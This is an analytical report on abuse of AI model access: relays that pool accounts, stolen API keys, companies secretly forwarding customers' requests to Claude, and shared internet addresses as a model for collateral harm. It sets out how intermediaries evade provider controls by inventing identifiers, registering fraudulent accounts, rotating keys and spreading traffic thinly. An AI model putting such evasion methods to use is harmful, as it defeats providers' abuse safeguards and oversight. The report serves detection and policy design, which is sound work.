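A provider that suspects an intermediary can demand identifiers, limit what the intermediary may use, check who runs it, or end its access. Providers have used some form of all four. The proposals are about how providers should match their response to the evidence about identifiers.

| Response | Documented practice | Proposal | Effect on a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
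| Demand identifiers | OpenAI reserved the right to revoke GPT-5 access from developers who refused after repeated harmful requests | Require them from every intermediary and test their quality | Small, because the relay can invent them |
| Limit models or volume | OpenAI requires approval for its cyber models | Keep untraceable traffic off the riskiest models and cap its volume | Moderate, until the relay adds accounts |
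| Verify identity | Anthropic asks selected users for an ID document and a live selfie | Repeat the check when traffic starts to look pooled | Depends on how long each account survives |
| End access | Anthropic bans relay accounts and linked networks | Combine bans with test purchases that find replacement accounts | Immediate but often brief |

Demanding identifiers works best as a first step, because it separates careless developers from the rest. A developer who forgot the field can fill it in within days. If a developer instead supplies identifiers that change mid-conversation, the provider has a stronger reason to act than it had when the field was empty.

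Limits are more suitable than a complete ban while the evidence is still unclear. If a provider restricts an honest app to weaker biology answers until the app's identifiers improve, most of its users will hardly notice, whereas a ban on the same evidence would take the service away from all of them.

Anthropic's identity checks began in April 2026. They use the verification company Persona, according to Okta's *free tokens for sale*. Qian expects relays to get around them with forged documents, deepfakes or recruits in poorer countries. The checks still add to a relay's costs, and this matters more the sooner the provider detects pooling. Suppose each verified identity costs a relay $30 and the relay sells usage at a tenth of the official price. If an account supplies $3,000 of usage before it is closed, the relay earns $300 and the identity costs 10 per cent of that. If the provider closes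 the account after $100 of usage, the relay earns only $10 and loses money.

Some grounds for ending access don't require the provider to tell users apart. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any entity more than 50 per cent owned by companies based in unsupported regions, such as China, wherever the entity operates. Location signals are riskier grounds. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones and later said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods. China shares its time zone with Singapore, where Anthropic offers Claude, so the time of day can't distinguish a relay in Shanghai from an ordinary customer in Singapore.

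A provider could also reduce the demand for relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics and partnerships in which researchers in supported countries run queries for co-authors elsewhere. They also propose a simple way for customers to check with the provider that a service delivers the model it advertises. Customers would then have their own reason to avoid dishonest sellers, and each check could show the provider which account the seller was using.

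## Stolen keys: when the owner and intruders share a credential

A relay's operator knows its customers and chooses what to tell the provider about them, but the owner of a stolen key doesn't know the intruders exist, so it can't report them. Any identifiers the owner sends cover only its own users.

With a stolen key, the provider has two advantages that it lacks with most relays. It can compare the key's current traffic with its record of traffic from before the theft. It can also stop the intruders without telling them apart from each other, since none of them has a right to use the key.

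### Three incidents

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to AI services through other companies' accounts. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the network used keys stolen from several customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was making prohibited images with customers' keys.

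The complaint lists seven suspected end users. Four made harmful images, but the other three, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, don't seem to have broken the content rules, so a classifier for prohibited images wouldn't have flagged them. The true number of users may be far higher. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces an emailed tip that one proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft didn't confirm the figure, and it suspected that several such emails came from members trying to blame each other.

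The access ended when Microsoft cancelled and replaced the customers' credentials. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the criminals' access once it discovered the activity. But the complaint describes activity from July 26 until at least September 17, so Microsoft may have found the affected customers one at a time. Microsoft also obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and warned that the group would probably resume if it got more keys.

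In the second incident, intruders used a key that belonged to an unnamed Anthropic customer. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. For about three weeks they used the key to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to work on a criminal online shop. Anthropic doesn't say how many people used the key or how it noticed them. It banned accounts linked to the group and contacted victims and authorities. Banning the intruders' own accounts would not have stopped them from using the customer's key, and Anthropic doesn't say who disabled that key, or when.

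The operators of Poison Claude, a resale service that Okta described in 2026, apparently didn't steal anyone's key. They advertised that they pooled accounts with promotional credit, such as the $100 that AWS offered new customers, and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Okta thinks the accounts were probably registered fraudulently. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, therefore treats the service as an example of fake sign-ups and discusses the takeover of real accounts separately.

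Okta found Poison Claude through underground advertising. A status page that the operators had left exposed listed 881 users, 872 of them active. "Active" may mean only that an account was open, since 99 per cent of users had that status. Okta does not say the access has ended. Cloudflare put a warning in front of the main website, but as of July 16, 2026 it had declined to act against the address that customers' software connected to.

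Poison Claude used new accounts, so a provider could not have caught it by comparing their traffic with past traffic. Suppose each of its 872 users consumed $20 of Claude a month at official prices. The service would need the credit from about 174 accounts a month, and if it used them one at a time, each would last about four hours. A provider has to look for signs of pooling or false registration instead, as it does with other relays.

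### How intruders change a key's traffic

A stolen key has a history of use by its owner. Suppose an insurer's claims staff use an internal assistant that sends 10,000 requests on a typical working day, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Intruders then add 2,000 requests a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and a quarter of these are about network security. The table compares the insurer with a research group that faces the same intruders but runs experiments day and night on hundreds of rented machines.

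| Requests in one day | Insurer, before | Insurer, after | Research group, before | Research group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 12,000 | 200,000 | 202,000 |
| Between midnight and 6 a.m. | 100 | 600 | 50,000 | 50,500 |
| From unfamiliar network addresses | 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| About network security | 5 | 505 | 10,000 | 10,500 |

The insurer's total is only two standard deviations above normal, which chance alone would produce about one day in 44. But the insurer's night traffic is six times its previous level, its security questions have increased a hundredfold, and 2,000 requests come from addresses it has never used. On the research group's key, no count rises by more than 10 per cent.

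Each of these changes can have an innocent cause. A new product may bring requests about new subjects at new hours, but they will normally come from the owner's servers. If the owner moves to another cloud host, requests start coming from unfamiliar addresses, but requests from the old addresses stop at about the same time. After a theft, the owner's traffic usually continues as before, and the intruder's traffic is added to it.

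The owner's habits provide two more clues. If every request from the insurer's assistant begins with the same standing instructions, 2,000 requests without them are suspicious. If the insurer attaches an identifier to every request, a sudden fall from 100 to 83 per cent in the share of requests that have one is also suspicious. An intruder could prevent that drop by inventing identifiers, but the owner wouldn't recognise them.

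A baseline can also come to include the intruder's traffic. If the provider compares today's traffic with the average of the previous 30 days, an intruder who has been active for three weeks is part of 21 of those days and looks more normal each day. Comparing with an older period avoids this, but the provider may no longer have the text of those prompts. Microsoft stores Azure OpenAI prompts for up to 30 days, so a reviewer who discovers a three-week intrusion might have only nine days of clean text for comparison. Microsoft stores no prompts for customers who have turned abuse monitoring off. A provider could still keep daily counts of requests, hours and addresses without storing the text.

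Intruders can also spread their work over many keys. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who rotated among stolen keys and so blended in with the owners' traffic. The change in any one key's traffic may be too small to notice, but a single address that sends requests with the keys of 40 unrelated companies would still stand out. The provider would first have to rule out gateways that forward requests with their customers' own keys, because they produce the same pattern.

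### A quiet key and a busy one

Two thefts from early 2026 show how much telling an intruder from the owner depends on the owner's normal traffic. Maruccia reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February, someone used their key to run up $82,314 in charges in two days. That is about $41,000 a day, almost 7,000 times their usual $6.

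METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lost a similar amount per day without noticing. Intruders used its key for three weeks and consumed $600,000 of credit, about $29,000 a day, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR regularly runs huge experiments and was used to odd errors when it reached usage limits, so the signs of intrusion looked like ordinary work. Because a model developer had given METR the credit for free, there was no growing bill to alert anyone. METR has since started monitoring for unusual key use.

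An organisation like this can make intruders easier to detect by dividing its work among several keys. If the research group in the table used 40 keys with 5,000 requests a day each, 2,000 extra requests on one key would raise that key's traffic by 40 per cent but the group's total by only 1 per cent. The group could also replace that key without interrupting the other 39 projects.

### Replacing, restricting or suspending

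Under Microsoft's ordinary process for abuse on Azure OpenAI, the company emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the customer does neither, Microsoft may suspend the customer's access. When someone has stolen the key, the owner may first learn of the theft from that email.

| Remedy | Effect on intruders | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the key | All lose access until they obtain another key | The owner's engineers, and its users if the service stops during the change |
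| Restrict the key to certain models or addresses | Requests for other models or from other addresses fail | The owner, whenever it adds a server or needs another model |
| Cap spending | They can continue until they reach the cap | The owner up to the cap, then its users, who lose the service too |
| Suspend the owner | All lose access | The owner and all its users |

Replacing the key is usually the best first step because it works even if nobody knows which requests were the intruders'. Disabling the old key at once breaks the owner's programs until someone updates them, but leaving it active for an hour during the changeover gives the intruders another hour of use. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a theft in which more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours cost the victim nearly $1 million, or roughly $125,000 an hour. Few companies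 would lose that much from an hour without their AI assistant. Delay can also hurt outsiders, such as the organisations attacked through the key in the ShinyHunters case.

Replacing the key also helps test the owner's claim that it was stolen, since a dishonest reseller could blame its customers' misuse on a thief. If the misuse stops once the old key is disabled, theft becomes more likely. If the same misuse resumes under the new key, the owner may be involved, but an intruder who is still inside the owner's systems could have taken that key too.

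Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire soon after they are issued. If an owner changes its key every 30 days and a thief takes it on a random day, the thief can use it for 15 days on average. With a token that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes. Both figures assume that the thief can't also take the next key or token.

Kirk recommends capping usage and restricting keys to known network addresses. An address restriction would block all 2,000 of the intruders' requests on the insurer's key, unless they came through the insurer's own servers. Intruders are hardest to notice on the research group's key, but an address restriction would be much harder to maintain there because the group's machines change constantly.

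A $500 monthly cap, enforced immediately, would have saved the Mexican developers almost all of the $82,314. But at their average rate of spending, the intruders would have reached the cap in about 17 minutes, and the developers' own product would have stopped working for the rest of the month unless the developers raised the cap.

Suspending the owner is the hardest remedy to justify. In the earlier example of an app with 10,000 users and five abusers, blocking the whole organisation harmed 9,995 innocent people. If the abusers are outsiders with a stolen key, all 10,000 users are innocent, and so is the owner. A brief suspension may still make sense if the misuse is dangerous and the provider can neither reach the owner nor disable just the stolen key.

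### Who pays for the stolen usage

None of these remedies recovers what the intruders have already spent. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft alleges that they drained paying customers' balances, and it is seeking damages from the defendants. Google told the Mexican developers that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. In METR's case, the model developer bore the computing cost because it had donated the credit. Promotional credit similarly shifts the cost of Poison Claude's cheap access to the cloud company that offers the credit.

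A key may be stolen from a company other than its owner. Intruders broke into the hosting company Railway in October 2026 and took customers' secrets, which led to about $740,000 in AI charges. Under30CEO's *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill* reports that Railway is asking AI providers for refunds and will pay any charges they refuse to reverse.

If owners pay for everything, a provider earns money from stolen usage and has less financial reason to detect it quickly. One of the Mexican developers argued that providers should automatically stop or verify abnormal spending. Google has taken the narrower step of detecting and blocking attempts to use leaked keys with Gemini, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*.

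If providers refund everything, owners have less reason to protect their keys, and a customer who ran up a large bill could falsely claim that its key was stolen. It might be fairer for the owner to pay up to some multiple of its usual spending and the provider to pay the rest. With a cap of ten times their normal $6 a day, the developers would have owed $120 for the two days. The provider could check a claim of theft by comparing the addresses and subjects of the disputed requests with those of the key's past requests, but this would often be inconclusive for a key like METR's.

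## AI companies that sent their own customers' requests to a rival

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. The customers didn't know which provider was answering them.

### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, sent nearly 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in one ten-day period, most of them to Claude Opus. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, far below the rate of Alibaba's accounts. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly and the accounts had no other traffic, each account would have looked like it belonged to someone who used Claude occasionally.

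According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text showing that a customer was using a coding tool such as OpenCode or Claude Code, and sent requests from some of those customers to Claude Opus. Developers can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so some of them may have chosen DeepSeek in Claude Code but received responses from Claude.

Xiaomi, by contrast, saved its customers' sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to make training data. Anthropic found no sign that these customers received Claude's answers instead of MiMo's, but the replays still sent their words to Anthropic.

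| | Moonshot | DeepSeek | Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answered the customer | Claude, for forwarded requests | Claude, for forwarded requests | MiMo |
| Forwarded customer requests | Nearly 300,000 in ten days | No figure published | None found |
| All exchanges attributed to the company | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |

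The totals in the last row cover everything Anthropic attributed to each company, including work on training data. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests are only 1.3 per cent of its total, but they come from a single ten-day period, so the number it forwarded overall could be much higher. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many customers the forwarding affected.

Moonshot also saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges for training. The forwarding may have cost it little, because it could have bought Claude answers from relays for roughly what it charged for Kimi answers. IT之家's *Claude等AI失宠* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, cites an OpenRouter manager who said Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than leading American ones, and relays often sell Claude at a similar discount.

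### Telling a forwarded request from a replayed one

A provider sees the requests it receives and the answers it sends, but not what appears on the customer's screen. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that customers saw Claude's answers. One way to check is to look at the conversation history that apps resend.

Suppose a customer asks Kimi to repair a program, and Moonshot forwards the request to Claude. Claude suggests renaming a file, and the customer replies that the new name broke a test. The next request contains Claude's suggestion followed by that reply, which the customer could hardly have written without seeing the suggestion. In a replayed session, the history would contain answers that Claude never gave.

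Grouping requests by writing style can fail if software wrote them. Anthropic found that Xiaomi also had Claude invent conversations, including both the developer's requests and the model's replies. A provider that grouped this traffic by style might count developers who don't exist.

### Why blocking one user would change nothing

Here the intermediary itself was the abuser, whereas with most pooled keys the provider is looking for a few abusers among honest users. Most of the intermediary's customers were doing ordinary work with a product they had chosen, and they had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

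Suppose Moonshot's 300,000 requests came from 10,000 customers, and Moonshot attached an accurate customer identifier to each request. Anthropic would have a separate history for every customer, and nearly all would look harmless. Blocking one customer would remove about 30 requests, or 0.01 per cent of the traffic. Moonshot could answer that customer with its own model, Kimi, instead, and the customer might never notice.

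The earlier tests for invented identifiers wouldn't help either, because Moonshot's customers are real people. Accurate identifiers for them would last for weeks, stay the same within a conversation and show a natural mix of light and heavy use.

Buying access to Kimi and sending it test phrases could work much better, because finding one of those phrases in Anthropic's own traffic would be strong evidence of forwarding, whatever identifier came with it. If Moonshot forwarded one request in 100 at random, 300 test requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that reached Claude. With DeepSeek, the testers would have to use a coding tool, and they would need many accounts because DeepSeek forwarded requests from only some of the customers who used one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it tried this.

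Choosing the unit of enforcement is also easier than usual. If Anthropic closes every account that Moonshot uses, Moonshot's customers get answers from Kimi, the model they asked for. Only any unrelated customers of the same proxy network would lose service.

Some customers whose requests are forwarded to Claude may themselves break Anthropic's rules. If a customer of Moonshot's Kimi asks for malware, Claude can refuse, but banning the customer makes little sense because they have no relationship with Anthropic and can't learn of the ban or appeal it. Investigators could also mistake the flagged request for Moonshot's own work.

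### Dating apps with the same problem

Anthropic also describes an intermediary that was not an AI company, a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were AI personas run on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio got its access through Chinese resellers and rotated among accounts.

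The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was charging people who thought they were writing to a human. Some of these people told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. An accurate per-user identifier would have pointed to the victims, though it could have helped investigators count them.

Anthropic banned the accounts of the studio and its employees. In this case, cutting off everyone behind the intermediary protected the end users, at least until the studio found another model.

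### What the requests revealed

Anthropic learned a great deal about the three companies' customers from the text of their requests alone.

One Kimi user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working login credentials belonging to several major Chinese companies.

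The requests DeepSeek forwarded included working credentials for a Russian government database, sent by an IT operator who was handling data from an agency linked to the defence ministry. Other requests came from engineers building police software that used national ID numbers to match people's movements to police records. An employee of a Chinese technology company submitted the specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme.

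The sessions that Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of those users had reached MiMo through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic has no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

The person on the Chengdu cameras wasn't a customer of any of these companies, so even a perfect system for identifying end users would not have covered that person.

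### Duties to people who never chose the provider

Moonshot and DeepSeek had the clearest duty, which was to tell customers where their requests were going. Anthropic considers the three companies' practices likely inconsistent with privacy laws and with the companies' own terms, but doesn't name a law. The EU's data protection law generally requires a company to tell customers in Europe which recipients, or at least which kinds of recipient, get their personal data. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot notified anyone.

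Anthropic's own duties are less clear, because it didn't ask for this data and had to read some of it to investigate. The most urgent question is whether it warned the owners of the working credentials, as anyone who finds another company's password would normally be expected to do. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it doesn't say whether it warned these owners or what it told governments about the people involved. Giving a US agency the password to a Russian database would be very different from telling the database's owner to change it.

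If a customer asks Moonshot to erase a conversation, Moonshot can erase its own copy, but Anthropic may still have another under a fraudulent account. The customer doesn't know to ask Anthropic, and Anthropic would have trouble finding the conversation without searching the text. A provider could therefore reasonably delete such material once it has finished its investigation, without waiting for a request.

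Publishing the cases also risks identifying users. Anthropic gave more detail in the Moonshot case than in the biology cases, naming the city and describing the cameras' locations. That might be enough for the user's superiors to work out who uploaded the data. But publication may have been the only practical way to alert Moonshot's customers. They still can't learn from it whether their own requests were among the 300,000.

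### How a customer could have noticed

Buyers of a resold model can compare its answers with those from the model's maker. Moonshot makes Kimi, so a customer who checked against Moonshot's own service might have been comparing two sets of answers from Claude.

Customers have a better reference when a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can run the model on a trusted machine and compare its answers with those from the company's service. The comparison has to use the customer's normal software. If DeepSeek's forwarding affected only people using coding tools, a test typed into a plain chat window would have missed it.

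Long chains of intermediaries make this harder. A programmer's request might go from a coding tool to a gateway, then to a Chinese AI company, then through a proxy network to Anthropic. The programmer may have read the tool's privacy policy and perhaps the gateway's, but neither would mention the proxy network or Anthropic if the gateway didn't know about them.

Many Western companies are now near the start of such a chain. According to IT之家, Chinese models accounted for more than 30 per cent of US companies' weekly OpenRouter use from February 2026, peaking at 46 per cent. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June to save money. Nobody has reported that Lindy's requests ended up back at Claude, and because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, they may run on another company's servers. But a customer in Lindy's position would have no easy way to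 tell whether its requests were being sent on to Claude.

### Replies and independent evidence

Moonshot declined to comment on the accusation, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation, but that statement doesn't address whether Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests.

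No independent evidence of the forwarding has become public. Anthropic competes with these companies and was preparing to sell shares when it published the report, so it stood to benefit if customers lost trust in those companies. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told the reporters that the same conduct by Anthropic or one of its competitors would be "a large privacy scandal".

According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has published evidence tracing much of a July 2026 distillation campaign to people linked to Moonshot. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, or about four each. Moonshot spread its requests across its Claude accounts in a similarly thin way, so this evidence makes Anthropic's broader account of Moonshot more plausible. But it doesn't show that any of the requests came from Moonshot's customers.

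The Chinese government apparently took the accusation seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the investigation, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials visited both companies to interview executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. The officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, possibly in breach of China's data security laws.

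*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) explains that the regulator first summoned all seven companies Anthropic named, then concentrated on these two because of the examples in the report. Alibaba's campaign was far larger but was not the focus, which suggests that the regulator cared more about what had left China than about distillation.

An open investigation doesn't confirm that the companies forwarded requests. As of September 22, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and it doesn't appear to have announced a result since. But it is better placed than outside researchers to settle the question, because it can demand the companies' records of where they sent each request.

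## Shared internet addresses: a measured case of collateral harm

No AI provider appears to have published how often people lose service because they share an API key with an abuser. Websites have a similar problem with internet addresses, and researchers have measured part of the harm there. Many sites slow down or block an address that sends too many requests or has a bad reputation, even though hundreds of unrelated households may share it.

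### How subscribers come to share an address

Data sent over the internet carries the address it came from. IPv4, the older of the two addressing systems in use, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and home routers have long conserved them by letting several devices share one. A router gives each phone and laptop a private address that works only inside the home, then rewrites their outgoing traffic so that all of it seems to come from the router's own public address. Engineers call this network address translation, or NAT.

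In carrier-grade NAT, the internet provider repeats the process for its subscribers, sending the traffic of many homes or mobile phones out through one public address. It keeps a table of which connection belongs to which subscriber so that replies reach the right one. A website doesn't have that table, so hundreds of visitors may look like one.

VPNs and proxies also put many people behind one address, but their users usually know this, whereas subscribers don't choose carrier-grade NAT and rarely know about it. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who kept getting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The user's address was on many blocklists because somebody else behind it was running a spam campaign.

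### Cloudflare's comparison of shared and unshared addresses

Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so it can compare how those sites treat shared addresses and others. Nothing in a web request marks an address as shared, so Cloudflare trained a classifier to recognise the shared ones. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, October 2025) describes the classifier.

The researchers collected labelled examples in several ways. More than 9,000 measurement devices around the world traced the route from their own connection to their public address. If a trace showed a second private network beyond the home router, the internet provider was probably using carrier-grade NAT. Some providers also put terms such as "cgnat" in the public records for their addresses. These records can be out of date, so the researchers checked customer and market reports to confirm that the provider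 used the technology. They found VPN addresses in public directories and by subscribing to VPN services.

In *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues (2025) report 215,770 addresses with carrier-grade NAT, 179,448 used by VPNs or proxies, and 878,560 that were not shared on a large scale.

The classifier relies mainly on how varied an address's traffic is. A single scanning program can send a huge number of requests that all look alike, whereas a few hundred households use many kinds of browser and visit unrelated websites. The classifier also uses information about neighbouring addresses, because internet providers tend to use whole blocks of addresses for carrier-grade NAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered.

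Cloudflare's classifier was right 98 per cent of the time on test addresses from blocks it had not seen in training, and 96 per cent of the time on separate data from proxies and a mobile provider. These figures may overstate its accuracy on the internet as a whole, where shared addresses are much rarer than in the training data. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, classed only 1.6 per cent of active IPv4 addresses as shared by large numbers of people. If a classifier wrongly labelled 2 per cent of the rest as shared, more than half of the addresses it labelled as shared would be mistakes. Cloudflare's classifier probably does better, since its errors mostly involved mistaking VPNs for carrier-grade NAT.

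Cloudflare then compared how much of each address's traffic looked automated and how often websites rate-limited the address, that is, restricted its requests after it sent too many in a given time.

| | Carrier-grade NAT addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests labelled as bots, median address | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Requests labelled as bots, average over addresses | 7% | 13.1% |
| How often websites rate-limit them | Three times as often | Baseline |

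Websites restricted shared addresses far more often than unshared ones, although shared addresses had no more bot traffic. This is probably because shared addresses sent about 16 times as many requests, so they would reach a fixed limit more often even if nobody behind them did anything unusual. Cloudflare's own bot detection, which scores each request, did not show the same bias. The extra restrictions came from rate limits that Cloudflare's customers had set.

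Shared addresses may have a lower average bot rate because other users' traffic dilutes the bot traffic, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the people behind them behave better. Dilution also helps explain why most shared addresses had bot rates below 15 per cent, while some unshared ones, which carried only bot traffic, reached 100 per cent.

The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the study shows how often websites limited shared addresses but not how many legitimate requests they refused or how long people had to wait.

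### Which regions bear the cost

Carrier-grade NAT accounts for the largest share of countries' addresses in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. Giotsas and Fayed trace this to the early internet, when organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses. By the early 2010s the regional registries had run out of unallocated addresses, so countries that came online later had to fit more people behind each one. African addresses also had more kinds of browser and device behind them than addresses elsewhere, which suggests that each one serves more people. Heavy reliance on mobile networks, where carrier-grade NAT is common, also increases address sharing.

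Many networks with more addresses than users still have their users share addresses, so scarcity isn't the only cause. Brazil, India and the United States have the most shared addresses in absolute numbers.

Hsu and colleagues found the same regional pattern with a different method, using logs from Akamai, another company that delivers web content. In July 2025, shared addresses sent 41.1 per cent of all IPv4 requests. They sent more than half of requests in Africa and Asia, but only 32 per cent in North America and 29 per cent in Europe. In Somalia the figure was 97 per cent, so a subscriber there whose address is blocked can't easily find a connection that isn't shared.

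The newer addressing system, IPv6, has enough addresses for everyone, but adoption is uneven. Less than 20 per cent of Africa's shared IPv4 traffic came from networks where subscribers could also use IPv6, compared with about half worldwide. Meanwhile, the proportion of IPv4 traffic from shared addresses rose from 36 to 45 per cent between January 2024 and October 2025.

### Counting the machines behind an address

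A website would benefit from knowing how many people share an address. *A Technique for Counting NATted Hosts* (Bellovin, 2002) describes a way to count machines using a number that many computers attached to every packet of data they sent. This number helped the receiving computer reassemble packets that had been split up on the way. Many operating systems increased it by one for each packet, and home routers passed it on unchanged.

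Suppose packets from one address arrive numbered 1001, 52340, 1002, 1003 and 52341. They form two sequences, so they probably came from two machines. Bellovin's software added each packet to the sequence it fitted best, allowing for small gaps, and discarded sequences with fewer than 50 packets. To test it, he took traffic from an office wireless network, grouped the machines into sets of up to 16 and hid their addresses from the software. The software's count of machines was never off by more than one.

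The method worked less well on busy networks, because the number has only 65,536 possible values and two machines' sequences can collide. With 1,000 machines behind one address, as may happen with carrier-grade NAT, the counters would be about 66 apart on average. Bellovin's software accepted gaps of up to 64 in either direction, so a typical packet would fit about two machines' sequences.

Changes in operating systems made the method obsolete more widely. Attackers could also use the counter, for example to find out from outside which services a machine was running. As Daymude, Espinoza and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Taxonomy and Comparative Analysis of IPv4 ID Selection Correctness*, OpenBSD and the core of macOS switched to random numbers, Linux introduced separate counters for different connections or destinations, and Windows kept its single counter until Windows 8 in 2012. Random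 numbers form no sequence to follow, and separate counters make one machine look like several. Later researchers could still tell machines apart, but only by also using other technical details of their connections.

An AI provider could lose a clue in the same way. If it tells a key's users apart by an accidental feature of their software, such as the order in which a program lists its headers, a single update may remove that feature for reasons unrelated to tracking.

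Hsu and colleagues use the daily rhythm of traffic, a clue that is harder to remove. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of a hundred households rises and falls smoothly over the day. Their software looks for a strong 24-hour rhythm and checks whether three simple waves can reproduce most of the hourly pattern. When they combined traffic from addresses known or believed to serve one subscriber each, they needed between 45 and 160 addresses to pass this test. An address that passes therefore probably has at least 50 to 100 subscribers, though the test can't distinguish 100 from 10,000.

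This approach could suit API keys because it needs only hourly request counts, which a provider can keep even under zero data retention. But it would probably miss a relay with a dozen customers, and users in many time zones would flatten the daily rhythm of requests. Automated traffic can also look like shared use. Hsu and colleagues found that an AI search tool's crawler resembled a shared address because it fetched pages whenever people asked it questions. For a provider, this result would be partly correct, since many people were behind the requests even though a single program sent them.

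### Attempts to label the users or declare their number

Boucadair, Touch and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Potential Solutions for Revealing a Host Identifier (HOST_ID)*, compared nine ways for websites to learn which machine behind a shared address had sent a packet. In most of them, the equipment that shares the address would attach a label much like OpenAI's safety identifier.

They found that someone could forge the label or strip it out, and that the original might be lost when traffic passed through several layers of translation. They recommended against permanent labels because these would make people easier to track. They also warned that two different labels don't prove there are two machines, because a machine may get a new label when it restarts. The working group thought it too early to recommend any of the designs.

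A newer standard, *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, Bush and colleagues, 2026), needs much less from internet providers. It describes a public file in which a provider can state how many subscriber sites share a block of addresses. In one example, 4,000 sites share 256 addresses, or about 16 sites per address. A website could then raise its rate limits for that block without learning anything about individual subscribers.

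The standard acknowledges that an operator could falsely claim to use carrier-grade NAT to escape legitimate blocking. An operator could also invent small customers, respond to complaints by saying it had removed the bad one, and move the abuse to another address block. A relay could do the same with invented per-user identifiers. The standard's optional digital signature confirms only who is entitled to publish the file, not whether the numbers in it are true.

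### What carries over to API keys

An AI provider can likewise detect that a key is shared and then adjust its thresholds to the number of people behind it. Cloudflare explained in an earlier post that thousands of requests are probably normal if they come from thousands of people, but almost certainly automated if they come from one person.

It is less obvious how far to raise a threshold. Suppose visitors to a website average 10 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, and the site sets its limit for one person at 70, three standard deviations above the average. An address shared by 100 people would normally send 1,000 requests an hour and reach that limit in about four minutes.

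The site could multiply the limit by 100, but this would let a single bot use up everyone else's unused allowance. It could instead base the limit on how much the combined total normally varies. If people act independently, the standard deviation for 100 of them is 200, so the limit becomes 1,600. The table shows how many extra requests a bot could send each hour under each limit.

| People behind the address | Normal requests an hour | Room for a bot if the limit is multiplied | Room for a bot if the limit follows the total's variation |
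|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 6,000 |

The second limit lets a bot hide far fewer requests, but it could wrongly restrict everyone when many people are active at once, such as when concert tickets go on sale. Even under this limit, a bot can hide more requests as the group grows, so scaling thresholds with group size protects innocent users but doesn't solve the problem of detecting bots.

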